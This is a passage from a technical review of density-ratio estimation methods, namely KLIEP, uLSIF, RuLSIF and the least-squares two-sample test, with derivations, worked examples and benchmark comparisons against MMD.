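In the first experiment, Q was a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and P was the same distribution with its mean shifted by 1 in one coordinate. Each method estimated the ratio at 100 reference points, given 1,000 new points. The experiment was repeated 100 times for each value of d tested, from 1 to 20. When the two densities were estimated separately and then divided, the error rose steeply with dimension. KLIEP with cross-validation had significantly lower error than both this method and logistic regression, which trains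 a classifier to tell new points from reference points and converts its probabilities into a ratio. The results of every direct method depended on the bandwidth.

The second experiment tested the weights in their intended use, prediction under covariate shift. It used nine data sets with 7 to 21 dimensions, with 100 training points and 500 test points sampled with a bias so that training and test inputs differed. The table shows the average prediction error from the 2008 paper, relative to training without weights.

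| Data set (dimensions) | KLIEP | Two density estimates | Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fm (8) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 1.38 |
| ringnorm (20) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average of all nine | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Dividing two density estimates gave a higher average error than ignoring the shift. Kernel mean matching reduced the average error by 2% at its best bandwidth and increased it by 20% at its worst, and a user would not have known which bandwidth to pick. KLIEP chose its own bandwidth and reduced the average error by 5%. That gain is modest, since the standard deviation between trials was about 35% of the unweighted error, and dividing density estimates did much better than KLIEP on the ringnorm dataset. The authors also deliberately used simple prediction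 models, because weighting has no advantage for very flexible ones.

None of these experiments measured how often KLIEP detects a shift. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues mention anomaly detection and feature selection among other possible uses of the ratio, but not two-sample testing.

### From KLIEP to a two-sample test

The estimated ratio r̂ leads easily to a test for shift. If r̂ were the true ratio, the average of log r̂ over the new data would estimate KL(P ‖ Q), which is zero only when P and Q are the same. In the running example, log r(x) = 0.5x − 0.125 and x averages 0.5 under P, so the divergence is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

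A variant of KLIEP shows the estimate at work. The log-linear version, which Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, sets beside the original, models the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum of features and builds the constraint into the formula. With x itself as the only feature, it maximises

θ × (average of the new data) − log(average of exp(θy) over the reference data).

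With unlimited data from the running example, the average log ratio is 0.5θ − θ²/2, which peaks at 0.125 when θ = 0.5. This model contains the true ratio. A sum of Gaussian bumps can only approximate it, because the bumps fall toward zero on the right while the true ratio keeps growing. With unlimited data, any model that satisfies the constraint gives an average log ratio of at most KL(P ‖ Q), so a poor model understates the shift.

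Small samples instead push the estimate upward, because KLIEP fits r̂ and computes the average on the same points. With 100 points per sample and the one-feature model, the estimate averages about 0.01 when P and Q are the same and about 0.135 in the running example. For the six brightness values, the bump model gives (log 0.75 + log 10.1 + log 16.5)/3, or about 1.61, which is large but unreliable because each sample has only three points. The one-feature log-linear model has no solution for these values. The average of the new values, 4.67, exceeds the largest reference value, 4, so raising θ always increases the objective.

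The permutation test accounts for the upward bias if the user refits KLIEP after each shuffle, because the estimates from the shuffled samples are then biased upward too. As with any statistic, a bad estimate reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. This matters when P and Q are far apart, because samples from one then carry little information about the other, a problem Liu cites as the "density chasm", and the estimated ratio is unreliable. But the shift is usually easy to detect when P and Q are that far apart.

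### What the test costs

Every shuffle requires a new fit by iterative optimisation, so 999 shuffles take 1,000 optimisations, including the one for the original data. MMD needs only one matrix of kernel values for the pooled points, and each shuffle changes how its entries are summed.

Cross-validation greatly increases the computation. It uses only the new data, so the bandwidth depends on the labels and has to be chosen again in every shuffle. With ten candidate bandwidths and five parts, each shuffle takes 51 fits, and a test with 1,000 shuffles takes 51,000. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance in the pooled sample would avoid this, but it would give up cross-validation, the feature that distinguished KLIEP from kernel mean matching. The random choice of centres from the new data also has to be repeated in every shuffle, unless a centre is placed at every pooled point. In the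 2008 paper, which had a different purpose, placing centres at both samples gave no better accuracy and took slightly more computation.

KLIEP uses the reference data only to compute the vector b, so after one pass over them, the amount of computation per iteration doesn't depend on how many reference samples there are.

### The logarithm near zero

The logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a single new point can dominate the statistic. If the estimated ratio is 0.0001 at one of 100 new points, its logarithm is −9.2, which lowers the average by 0.092, about three quarters of the 0.125 that the test is meant to detect.

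In the running example, the true ratio is rarely close to zero at a new point, and even at x = −3 it is 0.2. Tiny estimates come from the model, because a sum of bumps is almost zero far from all of its centres. A point five bandwidths from the nearest centre has a kernel value of about 0.000004. During fitting, such a point has a strong effect on θ, which raises the estimated ratio there. During cross-validation, a held-out point has no effect on θ, so one outlying value may be enough to shift the choice towards a wide bandwidth.

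The theory has the same difficulty. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues proved that KLIEP converges to the best ratio in its model, but their proofs assume that the true ratio stays between two positive bounds, and the ratio in the running example does not. Under that assumption, the error shrinks like 1/√n when the basis functions are fixed and slightly more slowly when the number of kernels grows with the data. They measured the error with the Hellinger distance, which uses square roots, because the KL divergence is unstable near zero.

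### One family of methods

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, later showed that these methods differ mainly in how they penalise errors. Choose a strictly convex function f. The Bregman divergence from r to r̂ is the gap between f(r) and the straight line that touches f at r̂, averaged under Q:

average under Q of f(r) − f(r̂) − f′(r̂)(r − r̂).

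This contains the unknown ratio r, but only in two places. The average of f(r) doesn't depend on the model. In the other term, the average of f′(r̂)·r under Q equals the average of f′(r̂) under P, since rq = p. What remains can be estimated from the two samples:

(average of r̂f′(r̂) − f(r̂) over the reference data) − (average of f′(r̂) over the new data).

With f(t) = t log t − t, the criterion becomes the reference average of r̂ minus the new-data average of log r̂, which is KLIEP's criterion once the reference average of r̂ is fixed at 1. With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, it becomes a least-squares criterion. Logistic regression corresponds to another choice of f. Kernel mean matching gives the same solution as unregularised least squares when both model the ratio with kernels centred on the reference points.

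The choice of f determines how much an error counts at each value of the ratio. For small errors the divergence is about f″(r)(r̂ − r)²/2, averaged under Q. For KLIEP f″(r) is 1/r, so an error of a given size counts ten times as much where the ratio is 0.1 as where it is 1. For least squares f″ is 1, so errors of the same size count equally. Because f′ is also linear, the best coefficients solve a system of linear equations if they are allowed to be negative. The resulting method, uLSIF, needs no iteration and is fast enough to refit for every shuffle.

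## uLSIF and the least-squares two-sample test, 2008 to 2011

Unconstrained Least-Squares Importance Fitting (uLSIF) models the ratio as KLIEP does, as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, but it finds the weights by least squares. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, start from the squared error of the model r̂, averaged over the reference distribution:

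½ × average under Q of (r̂ − r)².

Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

½ × (average under Q of r̂²) − (average under Q of r̂·r) + ½ × (average under Q of r²).

As with the Bregman divergences, the last term doesn't depend on the model, and the average of r̂·r under Q equals the average of r̂ under P. uLSIF therefore minimises

½ × (average of r̂² over the reference data) − (average of r̂ over the new data).

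For a sum of bumps, r̂(x) = θ₁k(x, c₁) + θ₂k(x, c₂) + …, this is a quadratic function of the coefficients θ. Let H be the matrix whose entry for a pair of centres is the reference average of the product of their two bumps, and let h be the vector of new-data averages of each bump. Adding a penalty λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, which prevents overfitting, and setting the gradient to zero gives

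θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix. The last step sets any negative coefficient to zero. With at most 100 centres, chosen as in KLIEP, a computer has to solve at most 100 linear equations.

### A fit by hand

Take the six brightness values again, with bandwidth 1. Two bumps, centred at 3 and 5, are enough to show the method.

| Image | Bump at 3 | Bump at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 1 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
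| Reference, 2 | 0.607 | 0.011 |
| Reference, 4 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| New, 3 | 1.000 | 0.135 |
| New, 5 | 0.135 | 1.000 |
| New, 6 | 0.011 | 0.607 |

The averages of the new rows give h = (0.382, 0.581). The entries of H come from the reference rows. The average of the squared first column is 0.251, the average of the squared second column is 0.123, and the average product of the two columns is 0.125. With λ = 0.1 the equations are

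0.351θ₁ + 0.125θ₂ = 0.382
0.125θ₁ + 0.223θ₂ = 0.581

and the solution is θ = (0.20, 2.49). The estimated ratios are 0.03, 0.15 and 1.64 at the reference values and 0.54, 2.52 and 1.52 at the new ones. KLIEP also ranked the reference images in this order. Its estimates averaged 1 over the reference data, as the true ratio does, whereas these average 0.60. uLSIF has no such constraint, and the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

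### Negative ratios and the constrained predecessor

Without the penalty, the same equations give θ = (−1.68, 6.45), and the estimated ratio at brightness 2 is −0.95, although a ratio of densities cannot be negative. Kanamori and colleagues first developed a method that prevents this, Least-Squares Importance Fitting (LSIF). It minimises the same squared error but requires every coefficient to be at least zero, and its penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients. Without a penalty, LSIF gives (0, 4.73) in the example. Clipping the unconstrained solution at zero gives (0, 6.45), where the second coefficient is about a third too high because it still has the value that compensated for the negative one.

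LSIF solves a quadratic program, and its fitted coefficients are piecewise linear in λ, so an algorithm can follow them from a large λ down to zero and obtain the fit for every λ in one pass. In theory this makes tuning fast, but rounding errors accumulate along the way, and the matrices become nearly singular when the bandwidth is very small or very large. The solutions for small λ were often inaccurate, so Kanamori and colleagues dropped LSIF from their main experiments.

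Dropping the constraint changes the result little when the penalty is strong, since strong penalties rarely leave large negative coefficients. The hand calculation, with λ = 0.1, needed no clipping. The 2009 paper proves upper bounds on the gap between the two methods. In its simulations, which used 200 reference points and 1,000 new ones, the gap was small when both λ and the bandwidth were large.

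### Tuning and speed

uLSIF has two settings to choose, the bandwidth and λ. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one reference point and one new point, refits, and evaluates the squared-error criterion on the two removed points. It then repeats this for the next pair. Done naively with 100 pairs and a grid of nine bandwidths by nine values of λ, it takes 8,100 fits.

uLSIF needs only 81. Removing one reference point changes H by a very simple matrix, the product of one vector with itself, and a standard formula (Sherman–Woodbury–Morrison) then gives the new inverse from the old one. One matrix inversion per setting is enough for all 100 leave-one-out fits, and the result is exact.

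Kanamori and colleagues timed the methods on the shifted-mean task from the KLIEP paper. Including the search over the 81 settings, uLSIF was about five times faster than logistic regression. Their shorter 2008 paper, *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, put the speedup at five to ten times. They gave no figure for the speedup over KLIEP in either paper. In the 2009 paper, they plotted KLIEP's time only with the settings already fixed, which leaves out uLSIF's main advantage, its fast tuning. uLSIF is still among the fastest methods in that plot.

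Despite its speed, uLSIF had an error comparable to that of logistic regression, the most accurate method in the experiment. Logistic regression had done worse than KLIEP in the KLIEP paper, but there it had no penalty term.

The theory fits monitoring less well. Kanamori and colleagues prove that uLSIF's excess error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of reference points if the number of new points grows faster than the square of the number of reference points. Monitoring usually has more reference points than new ones.

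### The kernel version

Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011), in *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, removed the random choice of kernel centres from uLSIF. Their KuLSIF searches the whole reproducing kernel Hilbert space and penalises the norm of the function. The best function is still a finite sum of kernels, with one centred at every point of both samples. The kernels at the new points all have the same coefficient, and a linear system with one equation per reference point gives the other coefficients. With 10,000 reference points, the system has 10,000 equations, instead of the 100 needed with 100 random centres.

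The error of KuLSIF shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, if the true ratio belongs to the function space. Unlike the proofs for KLIEP, this one doesn't require the ratio to stay above some positive number. It does require the ratio to have an upper bound, and the paper notes that the ratio of two normal distributions with different means or variances has none, so the theorem doesn't cover the running example.

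### The Pearson divergence

A test needs a single number, and for least squares the natural one is the Pearson divergence,

PE = ½ × average under Q of (r − 1)².

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same. In the running example, the average of r² under Q is e^0.25, or 1.284, so the divergence is (1.284 − 1)/2, or about 0.142.

Since the average of r² under Q equals the average of r under P, the divergence has several equivalent forms. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, turn two of them into estimators by inserting r̂ for r:

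- short form: ½ × (average of r̂ over the new data) − ½
- long form: (average of r̂ over the new data) − ½ × (average of r̂² over the reference data) − ½

The short and long forms agree given the true ratio and unlimited data, but errors in r̂ affect them differently. If r̂ is 10% too high everywhere in the running example, the short form gives 0.206 instead of 0.142, and the long form gives 0.136. The long form is the uLSIF criterion with its sign reversed, minus ½, so it reaches its maximum at the true ratio, and small errors near there have almost no effect on it.

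Yamada and colleagues prove that when the model contains the true ratio and has no penalty, the large-sample variance of the long form doesn't depend on the model's complexity, while that of the short form generally does. In their simulations, the short form was slightly better with few samples. For the brightness values, the long form gives 0.58 and the short form 0.26, so three points per sample are too few for a precise estimate.

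Neither form contains a logarithm, so a new point with an estimated ratio near zero can't dominate the result as it can with KLIEP. Large ratios can dominate the long form, because it squares them.

The Pearson divergence is an f-divergence, the average of f(r) under Q for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. In *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models*, Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010) looked for the f-divergence estimator with the smallest variance in large samples. They assumed that the true ratio belongs to a model with a fixed number of parameters, such as exp(θ₀ + θ₁x), which contains the ratio from the running example.

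Logistic regression, not least squares, is then the best way to fit the ratio. The best divergence estimate from the fitted ratio is the sum of f(r̂)/(1 + ρr̂) over every point of both samples, divided by the number of reference points, where ρ is the number of new points divided by the number of reference points. For the Pearson divergence and samples of equal size, a point with a ratio of 10 adds 3.7 to this sum, whereas f(r̂) is 40.5. The long form is optimal in the same sense only under an extra condition on the model. These results don't carry over directly to bump models, which grow with the data and seldom contain the true ratio.

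### The least-squares two-sample test

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2010), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Two-Sample Test*, combined the uLSIF estimate of the Pearson divergence with a permutation test that refits uLSIF after every shuffle. Later papers call this the least-squares two-sample test (LSTT). The usual guarantee on false positives applies when the test uses one fixed statistic, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) states this guarantee for a wider group of kernel-based estimates.

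Sugiyama and colleagues reported that LSTT missed fewer real differences than a state-of-the-art test overall but produced slightly more false positives. Yamada and colleagues later ran LSTT with plain uLSIF in a benchmark for relative ratios, and their results show how large both effects can be.

The benchmark used ten classification data sets with 2 to 21 dimensions and 19 to 100 points per sample. To count false positives, it split the positive examples of a data set into two samples. To count misses, it replaced half of one sample with negative examples. It compared the LSTT with an MMD test that used an automatically chosen bandwidth and a permutation threshold. The MMD results differ between the long version of the paper and the conference version by Yamada and colleagues, but the LSTT results are the same. The table gives averages over the ten data sets at the 5% level.

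| Test | False positives | Real differences missed |
|---|---|---|
| LSTT with plain uLSIF | 9.6% | 45.8% |
| MMD, long version | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MMD, conference version | 3.3% | 46.9% |

On average, LSTT misses 1 to 7 percentage points fewer differences than MMD, but it raises two to three times as many false alarms. Allowing more false positives increases the power of any test. In the running example with 50 points per sample, running the z-test at the 10% level instead of the 5% level raises its power from 0.71 to 0.80. The averages therefore don't show that LSTT is the more sensitive test. The gaps between the tests are much larger on individual data sets. On the two-dimensional banana data, LSTT missed 10% of the differences and MMD missed 80% or 52%, depending on the version, a gap far too large for false positives to explain. On the solar flare data, LSTT missed 81% and MMD missed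 59% or 51%.

### Two directions and a doubled false positive rate

The design of LSTT probably explains the extra false positives. The Pearson divergence from P to Q generally differs from the one from Q to P, because each averages over a different distribution. If Q is N(0,1) and P has the same mean and twice the standard deviation, the ratio p/q grows so fast in the tails that its divergence is infinite, and an analyst who chooses that direction has no finite value to estimate. With the ratio q/p, the divergence is 0.256.

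LSTT runs the test in both directions and takes the smaller p-value. When P and Q are the same, each p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, but the smaller of the two can fall in that range more often. The rate would be 5% if the two always fell below 0.05 together, 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) if they were independent, and 10% if they never fell below 0.05 together. The benchmark average of 9.6% is near the top of this range.

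Yamada and colleagues also tested each direction separately on one-dimensional data where P and Q were the same. Each direction accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, while the smaller-p-value rule accepted it less often. They concluded that the rule has no critical influence on false positives. That is hard to accept for the ten data sets, where a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had almost twice that rate.

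The simplest fix is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so the user rejects only if the smaller of the two p-values is at or below 2.5%. This guarantees at most 5% false positives however the two directions depend on each other, but it reduces power. In the running example, the z-test at the 2.5% level has a power of 0.25 with 20 points per sample, 0.60 with 50 and 0.90 with 100, compared with 0.35, 0.71 and 0.94 at the 5% level. LSTT would lose a similar amount of power whenever the second direction adds no information. The user also needs at least 39 shuffles instead of 19, because the smallest p-value that 39 shuffles can give is 1/40, or 2.5%.

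A second repair usually loses less power because it accounts for how similar the two directions are. It uses the smaller p-value as the test statistic, since a permutation test works with any statistic. For the real labelling and each shuffle, the analyst ranks the divergence in each direction among all the labellings and keeps the better of the two ranks. The analyst then compares the real labelling's better rank with those of the shuffles. This controls false positives exactly as a single test does, and it needs no additional fits because LSTT already computes both directions for every shuffle.

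### Tuning inside the shuffles

The other possible source of false positives is tuning. The published steps of the test in the benchmark paper include computing a divergence for each shuffle, but don't specify whether to choose the bandwidth and λ afresh each time. This choice matters particularly for uLSIF because minimising the squared-error criterion is the same as maximising the long form of the Pearson divergence on held-out points. Cross-validation on the real samples therefore picks the settings that make them look most different from each other.

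The benchmark results can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the direction rule. The false positive rate reached 15% on the heart data and 14% on the titanic data, above the 10% that the direction rule alone can produce, but the excess is small enough to be chance. In the one-dimensional experiment, the false positive rate was about 5% for each direction alone, which suggests that tuning barely raised it there.

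LSTT users can avoid the question by retuning in every shuffle, which the closed-form leave-one-out score makes practical. With 999 shuffles and 81 settings, a test in one direction takes 81,000 inversions of a 100-by-100 matrix, and a test in both directions takes twice that. A KLIEP test of similar size needed 51,000 iterative optimisations with only ten candidate bandwidths.

### uLSIF and MMD on synthetic data

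*A Density Ratio Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Synthetic Data* (Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren, 2026) tests whether cross-validation picks good settings for detecting differences. It studies the artificial records that statistical offices release in place of private ones. An office with several versions wants to know which most resembles the real data. The paper simulates data from a known process and makes three synthetic versions of increasing quality. In the simulations with continuous variables, the worst version reproduces only means and variances, the next adds correlations, and the best also includes the non-linear relations. The paper then counts how often each measure ranks the three versions correctly over 500 repetitions, which guessing would do 17% of the time.

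| Data (points per sample) | uLSIF, cross-validated | uLSIF, fixed flexible settings | Nearest-neighbour KL divergence | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 continuous variables (100) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 50 continuous variables (100) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 50 continuous variables (1,000) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 mixed variables (100) | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 8 mixed variables (1,000) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
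| 8 mixed variables (2,000) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 points or more, uLSIF did at least as well as MMD, and clearly better on data that mix categorical and numeric variables. With 100 points, cross-validated uLSIF was no better than guessing on the mixed data. Fixed settings with a small bandwidth and a weak penalty did better, although they estimate the ratio less accurately at individual points. Volker and colleagues suggest averaging over many points smooths out the errors. KLIEP did substantially worse than uLSIF except with the smallest samples.

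These figures measure ranking, not power or false positives, and they come from one implementation of MMD. They still suggest that LSTT is tuned by the wrong criterion. Cross-validation selects the settings that estimate the ratio best, but a test needs the settings that best separate a real difference from noise. Gretton and colleagues chose the MMD kernel by this second criterion in 2012.

Volker and colleagues also avoid LSTT's problem with directions by fixing the direction beforehand. They always put the synthetic data in the denominator. Those data usually spread more widely than the real data, so this choice keeps the ratio from growing very large. A monitor can do the same if its operator knows which sample should be wider.

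The estimated ratio also shows where two data sets differ, as the witness function does for MMD. Volker and colleagues made synthetic versions of a US population survey with 5,000 people, in which many people receive no social security payments. A model that ignored this spike at zero had an average Pearson divergence of 0.405, compared with 0.104 for one that included it. The ratios at individual records also showed that the first model produced far too few people with payments around $12,000. Their free R package, densityratio, fits uLSIF, KLIEP and related estimators, tunes them by cross-validation and runs tests on the resulting divergences.

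## RuLSIF and the problem of unbounded ratios, 2011 to 2013

In the running example, the density ratio is about 4 at x = 3, 11 at x = 5 and 48 at x = 8, and it has no upper limit. Large values distort the estimate of the Pearson divergence because the long form squares the ratio at every reference point. About one in eight samples of 100 reference points contains a point beyond x = 3. Such a point lowers the estimate by at least 3.96²/200, or 0.078, which is more than half of the true divergence of 0.142.

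Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two degrees of the problem in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey across the sciences. In the milder case, the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average under Q. The running example is of this kind, with an average of 1.284. In the worse case, the average is infinite, for example when the new data have the same mean as the reference data but twice the standard deviation.

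### A ratio with a ceiling

Yamada and colleagues proposed to stop estimating the plain ratio. Their relative density ratio keeps the numerator and mixes some of the new distribution into the denominator:

r_α(x) = p(x) / (αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)), with α at least 0 and less than 1.

The denominator is at least αp(x) even where q is almost zero, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/α. Dividing top and bottom by q gives r_α = r/(αr + 1 − α), an increasing function of the plain ratio. The table shows the effect on the running example. Its last row gives the relative Pearson divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of r_α from 1 under the mixture.

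| | α = 0 (plain) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| x = 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 3.96 | 3.05 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| x = 5 | 10.75 | 5.44 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| x = 8 | 48.2 | 8.4 | 1.96 | 1.05 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Divergence | 0.142 | 0.107 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |

For any α below 1, the relative ratio equals 1 everywhere exactly when P and Q are the same. A test based on it therefore has the same null hypothesis as before, and α can affect only its power.

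At α = 0.5 the divergence is also symmetric, because the relative ratio of q to the mixture is 2 − r_α, which differs from 1 by the same amount as r_α. When one distribution has twice the standard deviation of the other, the relative divergence is about 0.08 in both directions, while the plain divergence is infinite in one.

### One change to the matrix H

Relative uLSIF (RuLSIF) fits r_α with the same sum of bumps, the same penalty and the same closed-form solution as uLSIF. Only the matrix H differs. In uLSIF each entry is the reference average of the product of two bumps. In RuLSIF it is

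α × (average of the product over the new data) + (1 − α) × (average of the product over the reference data).

Setting α = 0 gives uLSIF. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) applied the same fitting method to time series.

For the six brightness values, with bumps at 3 and 5, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the equations become

0.395θ₁ + 0.109θ₂ = 0.382
0.109θ₁ + 0.392θ₂ = 0.581

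and the solution is θ = (0.61, 1.31), compared with (0.20, 2.49) for uLSIF. The estimated ratios at the new values 3, 5 and 6 are 0.78, 1.39 and 0.80, where uLSIF gave 0.54, 2.52 and 1.52. The long form of the divergence falls from 0.58 to 0.10. Nothing in the fit forces the estimates below the ceiling of 2, though here they respect it.

The new H can also speed up permutation tests. When α equals the share of new points in the pooled data, which is 0.5 for equal sample sizes, H is an average over the pool. If the kernel centres and settings also stay fixed, shuffling the labels leaves H unchanged, so one matrix inversion is enough for every shuffle.

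### Why a smaller signal can be easier to detect

At α = 0.5 the true divergence in the running example is only a fifth of the plain one. Whether that costs power depends on the noise. Yamada and colleagues prove that the error of the long-form estimate is of order

c·M/√n + λ·max(1, R²).

Here n is the size of the smaller sample, M is the largest value of r_α, R measures how complex r_α is, and c grows with the spread of r_α under P and Q. The theorem assumes that r_α belongs to the function space of the kernel. In the running example, M is infinite at α = 0, so the bound gives no guarantee, but M is 2 at α = 0.5. When P and Q are the same, c is zero and only the second term remains, which can shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

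Read alone, this result flatters large values of α. As α approaches 1 the true divergence approaches zero for every pair of distributions, and a small error in estimating something close to zero is no achievement. The variance formula allows a fairer comparison. If the model contains the true relative ratio and has no penalty, the variance of the long form in large samples is

Var_P(r_α − αr_α²/2) / (number of new points) + Var_Q((1 − α)r_α²/2) / (number of reference points).

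In the running example with 100 points per sample, raising α from 0 to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 0.108 to 0.016, a factor of 6.8, and reduces the true divergence by a factor of 4.8. The true divergence is therefore 1.3 standard deviations above zero with the plain ratio and 1.8 with the relative one.

The permutation test's threshold also falls. Near r = 1, the deviation r_α − 1 is about (1 − α)(r − 1), so the divergences that arise by chance in the shuffles are multiplied by roughly (1 − α)², a fourfold reduction at α = 0.5. Relative to the threshold, the average estimate is slightly lower than before, and the gain comes from the estimate's smaller scatter. For a very slight shift, the same factor applies to the signal and the threshold, so α makes little difference. RuLSIF should help most with shifts that make the ratio large somewhere.

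### Recovering the plain ratio

A test can use the relative ratio directly, but the correct weights for training data under covariate shift are the plain ratio. Chen and colleagues list the relative ratio among the methods that gain stability by estimating a quantity other than the plain ratio.

Yamada and colleagues used relative weights to recognise activities from an iPod's accelerometer, with labelled data from 20 users and only unlabelled data from a new one. In telling walking from cycling, a classifier was 88.0% accurate without weights, 85.4% with plain ratio weights and 89.2% with relative weights (α = 0.5). The corresponding figures were 80.3%, 88.2% and 88.9% for walking against running, and 98.5%, 98.3% and 99.2% for walking against taking a train. Plain ratio weights, though correct in theory, did worse than no weights on the cycling task and, by only 0.2 points, on the train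 task. Yamada and colleagues attributed the loss on the cycling task to unstable estimates of the ratio.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use the relative ratio as a stepping stone. They fit r_α, cap it just below its ceiling, and convert it back with

r = (1 − α)r_α / (1 − αr_α).

The cap is necessary because converting a relative ratio back to an ordinary ratio magnifies errors near the ceiling, which is 2 at α = 0.5. There, a relative ratio of 1.83 converts to 10.8, but 1.78 converts to 8.1 and 1.88 to 15.7. At 2, the result is infinite. The cap loosens as the sample grows.

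They prove that the error of the relative ratio shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s ≥ ½ measures how smooth r_α is, and that no method can do better in general. For the plain ratio they also assume that the average of r^m under Q is finite for some m above 2, and the rate slows to n^(−(s/(2s+1)) × (1 − 4/m)). The exponent is halved at m = 8, and the bound does not shrink when m is 4 or less. The slower rate comes from converting the relative ratio back to the plain one, which a two-sample test does not need to do.

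In the running example, every such average is finite, so the exponent can be arbitrarily close to the better one. But the constants grow quickly, and the average of r⁸ under Q is already about 1,100. The theorem also doesn't cover normal distributions, because it assumes a closed and bounded input space. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) allows both the space and the ratio to be unbounded, and finds that the ratio's behaviour in the tails determines how well errors can be controlled.

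*Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) obtains a bound for a capped neural-network estimate. The bound approaches the rate for bounded ratios as more moments are finite. That rate is N^(−2s/(d+2s)) in d dimensions, where s is again the smoothness. With s = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 64 times as many points. Capping the ratio therefore deals with its tails, but convergence is still slow in high dimensions.

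### The two-sample experiments

Yamada and colleagues first ran the least-squares test (LSTT) with RuLSIF on one-dimensional normal data, at α = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. P was N(0,1). Q was the same distribution, the same distribution with its variance changed to 0.6 or 2, or N(0.5,1). The last case is the running example with P and Q exchanged.

For the shifted mean, the plain ratio is unbounded in both directions, and α = 0.5 gave the most power. For the changes in variance, the best α depended on the direction of the ratio. Where the ratio was unbounded, raising α made it easier to fit, but α = 0.95 was too high and made it almost constant. Where the ratio was bounded, small values of α did poorly. α = 0 and α = 0.95 each worked very well in some cases and badly in others, while α = 0.5 did reasonably well in all of them.

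The ten benchmark data sets used earlier to compare plain uLSIF with MMD are a harder test. Each row shows the percentage of real differences missed at the 5% significance level.

| Data set (dimensions; points per sample) | MMD, long version | MMD, conference version | LSTT, α = 0 | LSTT, α = 0.5 | LSTT, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana (2; 100) | 80 | 52 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| thyroid (5; 19) | 72 | 52 | 81 | 65 | 80 |
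| titanic (5; 21) | 79 | 87 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| diabetes (8; 85) | 38 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 57 |
| breast cancer (9; 29) | 91 | 87 | 75 | 80 | 79 |
| solar flare (9; 100) | 59 | 51 | 81 | 55 | 66 |
| heart (13; 38) | 47 | 53 | 28 | 40 | 62 |
| german (20; 100) | 59 | 56 | 55 | 44 | 68 |
| ringnorm (20; 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| waveform (21; 66) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average missed** | 52.5 | 46.9 | 45.8 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
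| **Average false positives** | 4.9 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 10.9 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowered both the misses and the false positives, so the improvement over uLSIF does not come from a looser test. However, RuLSIF missed more differences on five data sets and fewer on four, and most of the average gain comes from the solar flare and thyroid data sets.

Compared with the MMD results in the long version, LSTT at α = 0.5 missed fewer differences on six data sets, missed more on three and tied on one. Its average lead was 10.3 points, but only 2.8 without the banana data set. Compared with the MMD results in the conference version by Yamada and colleagues, LSTT did better on four data sets, worse on four and tied on two, and without banana MMD led by an average of 0.3 points.

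Even those leads overstate LSTT's advantage, because it again had the higher false positive rate. In the running example with 50 points per sample, the z-test has a power of 0.64 at the 3.3% level, 0.70 at 4.9% and 0.76 at 7.4%. Differences of that size could account for all of LSTT's lead over the conference version's MMD and more than half of its lead over the other MMD.

The excess at α = 0.5 is a little surprising. LSTT takes the smaller of the p-values from two directions, but both directions have the same true divergence at α = 0.5, so the second should add few false alarms. However, the two fits use different kernel centres and separately tuned settings, so their p-values can still differ.

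Some of the differences between the tests may also be due to chance. If each miss rate comes from 100 repetitions, the number Yamada and colleagues used in their real-data experiments on other tasks, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the gap between two such rates has a standard error of 7. On that assumption, the gaps in the long version exceed two standard errors only on the banana, breast cancer and german datasets, and barely on the last two. MMD's miss rate on thyroid differs by 20 points between the two versions, which is more than most of the gaps between the tests.

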